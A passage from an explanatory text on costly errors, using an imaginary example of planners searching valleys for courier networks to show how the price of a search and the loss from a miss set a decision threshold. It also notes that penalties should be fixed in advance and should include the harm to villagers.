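Whether a correction is worthwhile also depends on what each error costs. Suppose 15 of 100 valleys hide a courier network, and each network the government misses costs it $100 million in lost trade. The table compares three imaginary planners at two prices for searching a valley.

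| Planner | Valleys searched | Networks missed | Total cost at $5 million per search | Total cost at $30 million per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores undocumented networks | 0 | 15 | $1,500 million | $1,500 million |
| Searches selectively | 30 | 3 | $450 million | $1,200 million |
| Suspects every valley | 100 | 0 | $500 million | $3,000 million |

Suspecting every valley is far better than ignoring the networks and almost as good as searching selectively when searches are cheap, but it is the worst of the three policies when they are expensive. A search is worth making if the chance of finding a network exceeds the price of the search divided by the loss from missing a network. This threshold is 5% at the lower price and 30% at the higher.

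The researchers should agree on these penalties before they see any results, or they could choose values that favour their planner. The penalty for a search should also include the harm to people in the valleys, since soldiers looking for couriers may arrest villagers who were only carrying groceries.
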